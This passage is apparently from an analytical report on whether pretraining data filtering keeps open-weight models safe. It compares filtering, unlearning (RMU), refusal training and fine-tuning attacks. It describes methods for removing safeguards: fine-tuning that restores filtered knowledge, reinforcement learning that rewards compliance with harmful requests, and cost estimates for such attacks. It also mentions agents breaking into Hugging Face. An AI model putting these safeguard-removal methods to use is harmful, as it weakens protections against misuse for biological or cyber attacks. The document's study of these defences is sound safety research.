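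Besides withholding knowledge from the model, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching it falsehoods, because a model that had thoroughly learned wrong answers might be harder to teach the right ones. In 2025, Anthropic's alignment team had reported a successful proof of concept for changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents.

The researchers had a language model rewrite the biology papers in two ways. One version changed the advanced details but was meant to look plausible to a non-expert. The other altered the text radically and kept referring to high-school cell biology. They then mixed the false papers into the annealing data.

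The models trained on these false papers seemed slightly slower to relearn biology during fine-tuning, but only when scored on multiple-choice questions. The papers did not improve resistance to any other attack and sometimes reduced it. They also often raised biology scores, perhaps by making the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues' second explanation is that the language model rewrote each paper separately, without a shared plan. One rewritten paper might therefore give an enzyme one false function and the next paper another, so a model trained on them would have no consistent error to learn. The researchers suspect that their documents failed to implant coherent false beliefs, and conclude that future work may need carefully designed sets of documents.

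This leaves open whether a coherent set of falsehoods would work better. Such a set would have to cover thousands of facts without contradicting the true biology that the developer wants the model to keep, and it would have to persist while an attacker trained the model on correct papers. A related attempt on the models from the toxicity experiments used examples of compliant but incompetent answers and was also largely ineffective.

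### Teaching refusals to a model that lacks the subject

One objection to filtering is that a model may need training on a subject to recognise it and refuse to discuss it. The toxicity results partly support this, because models trained on more abusive text were sometimes easier to correct. If the same were true of knowledge, filtering would make refusal training less effective.

Rathi and Radford tested the objection on their 1.8-billion-parameter medical models, which they had already trained to chat. They fine-tuned each model to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer everyday requests normally. They repeated this training with three random seeds and counted refusals on new questions of both kinds.

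The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The loss-masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline and answered everyday requests normally. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

According to Rathi and Radford, token removal makes the task easier because the model only has to tell text that resembles its training data from text that doesn't. Toxicity is harder to recognise because the words in an abusive message also appear in novels, news reports and ordinary conversation, so the model has to judge how someone is using them.

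The probes described earlier support this. They identified medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in the baseline, and the small gap shrank as the models grew. But in 61-million-parameter models, neurology was much harder to separate from infectious disease after token filtering than after document filtering or no filtering. A developer could therefore train a token-filtered model to refuse medical questions in general, but would have trouble getting it to refuse questions about one branch while answering those about another.

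The explanation fits the other two filtering methods less well. The loss-masking model was also never trained to predict medical tokens, yet it refused no more often than the baseline. Those tokens did appear in its context during training, which may have made them familiar enough to weaken the contrast with other text. The document-filtered model was trained on medical sentences in articles about other topics, so its boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text was probably less clear.

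Document filtering's poor result may also depend on how the researchers taught the models to refuse. When they trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few everyday requests and did only slightly worse than the baseline on health questions. Token removal still performed much better. A developer who uses document filtering might therefore avoid most of the problem by changing the refusal training.

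The refusal training was also fairly weak. If token removal doubled the refusal rate, the baseline must have refused at most about half of the health questions. More thorough training might bring both models close to 100% refusal and leave little difference between them.

Even so, the experiment answers the objection for medicine. An ordinary user of a filtered model is better off with a refusal than with an attempt at a medical answer, which can be confidently wrong. For example, one model trained on filtered data called bone cysts a type of bacteria.

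Rathi and Radford conclude that safeguards from pretraining and post-training "can compound", but they tested this only on models that nobody had attacked. They did not fine-tune the refusal-trained models to see how long the refusals lasted, or test whether the models still refused when the prompt included a medical article.

### Unlearning applied to filtered models

Glarou and Jaggi's test of how much an unlearning method adds to filtering under fine-tuning appears to be the only one published in 2026. They applied RMU to their filtered medical models after pretraining and compared the results with the models they had trained with suppression steps. The table shows how many PubMed tokens each model needed to reach the unfiltered baseline's loss on medical articles. The brackets give that number as a multiple of the tokens needed with filtering alone.

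| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 (1.34) | 390,000 (3.05) |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 (1.43) | 470,000 (4.07) |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 (1.40) | 1,580,000 (13.53) |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 (1.47) | 2,090,000 (20.36) |

RMU made the attack about 40% longer, but the added resistance could combine with filtering's in several ways. Let *F* be the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo filtering alone and *U* the amount needed to undo RMU alone. If the two amounts add, undoing both takes *F* + *U*. If the same fine-tuning undoes both at once, it takes only the larger of *F* and *U*. If RMU instead makes every medical token less effective for the attacker, undoing both takes *mF* for some factor *m* above 1.

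Complete overlap would require *U* to be larger than *F*, which is unlikely because undoing RMU alone took less fine-tuning than undoing document filtering in Rathi and Radford's experiment. It is harder to tell whether the effects of filtering and RMU add or multiply. RMU added between 40,000 and 50,000 tokens to the fine-tuning needed at every model size, which suggests that they add. But RMU also multiplied the fine-tuning needed by a nearly constant factor, because the amount needed to undo filtering hardly changed with model size.

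Glarou and Jaggi did not attack RMU on an unfiltered model, so *U* must be estimated from another study. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. If that ratio held here, *U* would be about 70,000 tokens at 1.03 billion parameters and the sum about 170,000, compared with the 150,000 that Glarou and Jaggi measured. This rough estimate suggests that the gains mostly add, with some overlap. The early steep fall in the RMU models' loss also supports this, since it suggests that the attacker first repairs the disruption and then teaches the missing medical knowledge.

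Applying RMU to a token-filtered model would be a better test. Undoing token removal took 230,000 tokens at the largest model size. Undoing both should take about 280,000 tokens if RMU adds a fixed number to that figure, or about 340,000 if RMU multiplies it by 1.47.

By either rule, RMU adds little. At the 5,000 tokens per article assumed earlier, 50,000 tokens is ten medical papers. RMU also did further harm in biology, a neighbouring subject. At 1.03 billion parameters, the loss on correct answers to biology exam questions rose by 0.44 with filtering alone and by 1.13 with filtering followed by RMU.

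Suppression during pretraining did much better. Every 50 pretraining steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents. Gradient ascent ruined entire models in the earlier post-training tests, but here ordinary pretraining continued between the ascent steps and presumably repaired much of the damage. The largest suppressed model's biology loss was 0.59 above the unfiltered baseline, about half of RMU's increase. At 113 million parameters, however, suppression harmed biology about as much as RMU did.

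The twentyfold gain is less impressive on medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest model sizes until it had used tokens equal to 0.08% of the pretraining total, or about 16 million for the 1.03-billion-parameter models. The suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones, but no worse than the token-filtered ones. Suppression therefore delayed the recovery of medical loss but gave no lasting advantage over token filtering. They leave combining suppression with token filtering to future work.

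Suppression also has to begin before pretraining ends, so it can't help a developer who already has a finished filtered model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to make released weights resist later learning of capabilities, including ones the original model never had. This goal suits filtered models because an attacker has to teach them something new.

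### After the weights are public

Safeguards trained into the weights remain in place when someone downloads a filtered model and runs it unchanged. Refusals and circuit breaking can stop the model from helping with a hazardous document, which filtering alone would not do. They may also discourage people who lack the skill or patience to fine-tune.

These added safeguards offer much less protection once someone fine-tunes the model. Even benign fine-tuning undid circuit breaking on the unfiltered baseline, and it would probably weaken circuit breaking on a filtered model too. The filtered model's lack of knowledge is harder to reverse, though Rosati and colleagues found that its measured advantage depends partly on the attacker's method.

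O'Brien and colleagues therefore call for post-training methods that survive tampering and also stop a model from reasoning about hazardous knowledge in its prompt. No published method has been shown to do both. Rathi and Radford point to another defence, a classifier that monitors the written reasoning a capable model would need to work through an unfamiliar subject. The classifier would protect only models that run on the developer's own servers.

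For an attacker who can fine-tune, the main remaining obstacle is finding text on the missing subject, and the amount needed depends on the goal. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on more than 24,000 papers, and the models still performed worse than the baseline. In the open-book test, a single abstract was often enough for a model to answer a question. Filtering therefore does little to stop someone who already has the right document, but it can still hinder someone who needs the model to know which facts matter.

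## What the results mean for releasing open weights

Whether the hindrance from filtering justifies publishing a model's weights depends on how hard it is for an attacker to overcome and what else the attacker could use. Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for open release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The institute considers strict filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open models. In its tests on protein models, however, it found filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

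### The case for relying on filtering

Most people who fine-tune an open model only want to adapt it, but even that can weaken a safeguard. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance. In *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering withstood benign fine-tuning, but the paper reports no tests of merging or compression. Compression can hardly add facts to a model, but merging might if the other model contains information on the filtered subject.

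Filtering also hinders people who can't fine-tune a model themselves. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's research on AI and biotechnology, calls removing the safeguards of the open models her team tested "pretty trivial and low-cost". People who lack the skills to do this can use published "uncensored" versions of many open models, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). But an uncensored copy of a filtered model would still contain little information about the subject filtered from its training data.

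Someone who can fine-tune the model still needs text on the subject that was removed. The WMDP datasets and tests cost $200,000, but that included writing the exam questions, so the text alone would cost less. Even if the whole sum were spread over only the 24,453 biology papers, it would come to about $8 per paper. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take significant expert effort. That would be at least a hundred times the cost of computing for one run of their attack, which was about $100.

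They expect truly hazardous text to be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless proxy. But they point out that researchers don't understand well how the effort put into a dataset affects fine-tuning results. If a hastily assembled collection worked nearly as well as an expert one, getting the data would be a much smaller obstacle.

### Objections and replies

An obvious weakness in this case is that it relies on a small attack. Running the same attack for ten times as many steps would cost about $1,000. Attacks on larger models take more compute, but not a prohibitive amount. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train gpt-oss-120b, about 156 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models. An attack that used the same share of pretraining compute as the original attack would cost about $16,000,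 and the share may well be smaller for a larger model.

Filtering may force an attacker to find more text as well as more compute, since extra training steps on the same papers would mostly repeat what the model has already seen. This is plausible but untested, because the attack on the filtered biology models stopped after two passes over the papers. The need for more text would also matter less for large models, where a single $16,000 run would cost roughly as much as the data and several runs would cost more.

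An attacker also has to assemble the data only once. They can then share it, or publish the restored model for others to download. Restored copies might be rarer than uncensored ones, since many people want a model that doesn't refuse harmless requests and few want one retrained on a narrow hazardous subject. Sites that host models could also take down the copies they recognise. But a single privately shared copy would defeat the safeguard for everyone with access to it.

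An attacker could also have a stronger model write the text for fine-tuning. Developers already train on other models' output. For example, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab used data from existing open models in the final training phase of its own open model, Inkling. The attacker would need a model that knows the filtered-out subject and will write about it. If that model has open weights, the attacker could often use it directly instead of fine-tuning the filtered model.

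If the stronger model is closed, its developer can watch for suspicious requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The objection still applies when an open model contains the relevant facts but reasons poorly, because an attacker could use text it generates to add them to a filtered model that reasons better.

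Larger models may also need less text to relearn a subject. In the medical experiments, the amount needed to undo document filtering hardly changed with model size, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a language model above 7 billion parameters. Some open models in 2026 are over 400 times that size. It would be unwise to extrapolate that far, whether to argue for filtering or against it, so a developer who wants to rely on filtering has to try to undo it by fine-tuning the model it plans to release.

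Filtering also takes capabilities away from legitimate users. CBS News describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to those of attackers. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack. A model trained without cybersecurity data might have been less helpful.

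A legitimate organisation can teach a filtered model the missing subject, and it can usually find data and expert staff more easily than an attacker. The developer could also give vetted users a version trained on the full data. Both options suit virology better than cybersecurity, because few organisations need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses but nearly all have computers to defend.

### Comparing an attacker's options

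The benefit of filtering depends on the attacker's alternatives, which include using an existing unfiltered model or searching the scientific literature without a model. Let *N* be the value of the new model's help to the attacker, *r* the effort of removing its refusals, and *f* the effort of both removing its refusals and restoring its filtered knowledge. Let *A* be the value of the best alternative minus the effort it takes. The attacker gets the larger of *N* − *r* and *A* if the developer does not filter, and the larger of *N* − *f* and *A* if it does.

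If the unfiltered version of the new model would have been the attacker's best choice, filtering therefore costs the attacker

min(*f* − *r*, *N* − *r* − *A*).

Filtering sets an attacker back by the extra effort of restoring the removed knowledge or by the new model's lead over the best alternative, whichever is smaller. If the attacker would have preferred an alternative anyway, filtering doesn't set them back at all.

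The table shows five cases with invented numbers in arbitrary units, with *N* set to 100 and *r* to 1. Each option's value already accounts for the effort it takes.

| Situation | New model, no filtering | New model, filtered and restored | Existing unfiltered model | Literature search | Cost of filtering to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text is scarce, existing models are weak | 99 | 59 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
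| Text is easy to find, existing models are weak | 99 | 94 | 40 | 50 | 5 |
| Text is scarce, an existing model is nearly as good | 99 | 59 | 95 | 20 | 4 |
| Attacker cannot fine-tune, existing models are weak | 99 | — | 40 | 20 | 59 |
| Someone has published a restored copy | 99 | 99 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

An attacker who can fine-tune the new model still restores the filtered knowledge but has to work much harder. An attacker who can't fine-tune loses the most and has to use a weaker model. When an existing unfiltered model is nearly as good as the new one, the attacker uses that instead, so the filtered model's resistance to fine-tuning hardly matters.

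Someone who has collected thousands of papers to fine-tune a filtered model has already done much of the literature search, and the model can answer questions about those papers without fine-tuning if they are in its prompt. Fine-tuning is most useful when a skilled person prepares a model for others who could not find or understand the papers themselves.

All these values may be small compared with the difficulty of an attack. Guerra describes getting information from a model as "one small step" on a long path, since an attacker would still need materials, laboratory work and a way to use the result. She adds that it is very hard to test how much a model contributes to an attack as a whole, so nobody can put real numbers in the table.

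### How long the advantage might last

A filtered model's lead over unfiltered alternatives shrinks as other developers release better models. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months.

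Suppose a developer released a filtered open model as capable as the best closed one, while other open developers did not filter. At these rates, an attacker could expect an unfiltered open model of similar general ability in about four months, or of similar cyber ability in six or seven. Filtering would delay the attacker by at most that long. If the filtered model only matched existing open models, filtering would not delay the attacker, unless those models also lacked knowledge of the filtered subject.

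These figures are rough because a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict its hazardous knowledge of biology. They still suggest that filtering would protect for longer if all the leading open developers filtered the same subjects, since the other open models an attacker could use would then stop improving on those subjects.

### The fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It had removed harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from their pretraining data with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. It had also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. After pretraining, it taught the models to refuse harmful requests.

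Wallace and colleagues then attacked the larger model. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far better equipped than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, a project whose entire pretraining could have been paid for twice with a million dollars.

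The attack used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and the training program rewards the good ones. One stage rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving the model's general ability. Wallace and colleagues then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, with access to a command line.

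OpenAI judged the results against the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach High in either field.

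The biology version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High, on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, and beat o3 by one point on the other. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model with access to a browser. Fine-tuning barely changed the cybersecurity scores, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

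OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what open models could already do. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Two of the models compared, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during OpenAI's evaluation. In SecureBio's earlier comparison with DeepSeek, gpt-oss had looked further ahead. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models, so their worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

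### What the gpt-oss tests left out

To see whether reducing the biology data had an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose developers had not halved the biology datasets. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. The researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect and suggested that attackers might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

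That inference is weak for hazardous knowledge. Many biological facts appear in thousands of documents, so a model can learn them from half the data. A filter can keep out the facts that appear in only a few documents, and an attacker might gain much more by adding those documents back. The two models may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

The main attack did not include further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had removed, so it did not measure how quickly the model could relearn the missing knowledge. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that such pretraining might have raised the model's abilities beyond what reinforcement learning achieved. They attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and letting the model use a browser.

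OpenAI already had the missing documents and the staff to run that test. Without it, the results support the claim that gpt-oss stayed below a stated level of danger under a strong attack, but they don't show that filtering was the reason.

Outside experts also reviewed the attack. OpenAI showed an early draft and unpublished details to SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It declined, for example, to apply a stronger method of using the model in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little gain from doing more.

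Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with other open models, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added little to the last. In Epoch AI's index, the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, compared with 147.3 for o3 and 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b. The developer of such a model could no longer assume that its biology scores would fall below o3's.

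### Later open releases

Thinking Machines Lab used similar reasoning when it published Inkling in July 2026. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes its own evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study of the model's worst-case capabilities. The lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It did not give filtering as the reason, and it called the use of data curation or post-training to reduce dangerous capabilities "an active research question rather than an established solution".

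The Chinese developer Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot filtered cyber-related data out of both the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody had independently verified the scores.

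The filtered version failed twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it still succeeded on four-fifths of the test and did better than Moonshot's previous model. Exploiting a software flaw depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately preserved. An attacker may therefore have less to teach this model than a model that lacks biological facts.

Moonshot's comparison includes a version of the same model without the safeguard, which the gpt-oss tests lacked. The two published scores show only the gap between the versions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning both on the same data would show how much training the filtered version needs to catch up.

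### What a developer should report before release

O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. None gave precise details of what they removed, how and how much they removed, or how they judged the result. Outsiders cannot check a claim of durability without that information. The table lists the evidence a developer should provide and shows how much of it OpenAI's publications on gpt-oss included.

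| Evidence | Why it matters | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text removed at each training stage, with the filter's error rates | Missed text can leave latent knowledge | Said that it reused GPT-4o's filters and halved several biology datasets, but did not name those datasets or give error rates |
| Scores for an otherwise identical unfiltered model, even a smaller one | Gives the attacker's target | Used o4-mini, a different model |
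| Scores throughout fine-tuning on text about the missing subject | Measures the relearning cost | Tested reinforcement learning instead |
| Settings tried, unique text used and total cost of the search | A weak attack makes any safeguard look durable | Described the attacker's assumed budget and the general method |
| Results with and without documents or a browser | Separates stored knowledge from looking things up | Reported some results of both kinds |
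| Results after benign fine-tuning, merging and compression | Users make these changes routinely | Did not report them |
| The best existing open models after the same attack | Shows what the release adds | Compared them without fine-tuning |
| Attacks run by outside testers | Developers tend to overestimate their own defences | Had outsiders review the method and test the fine-tuned model |

A developer shouldn't publish the removed documents, because they would be useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs for that reason. Outside testers could see the documents under a confidentiality agreement, much as OpenAI's reviewers saw unpublished details of its fine-tuning data. The public report could then give the quantities, error rates and scores.

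A developer could afford the fine-tuning. At $16,000 a run, trying five learning rates on a model like gpt-oss-120b would cost about $80,000. Training an unfiltered model of the same size for comparison would cost far more, so the developer would probably compare filtered and unfiltered versions of a smaller model and fine-tune only the filtered version at full size.

The tests should also cover the exact model the developer releases. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which they say had similar abilities to the released model. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures so that users can check that a downloaded file matches the published one. A developer could put the same signature in its safety report so that anyone could confirm that the tested and released weights are identical.

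Finally, the developer should say before testing what result would stop the release. Otherwise it could respond to a bad result by changing the standard. It might decide, for example, to withhold the weights if fine-tuning that costs less than $100,000 makes the model dangerous, whatever other open models can do.
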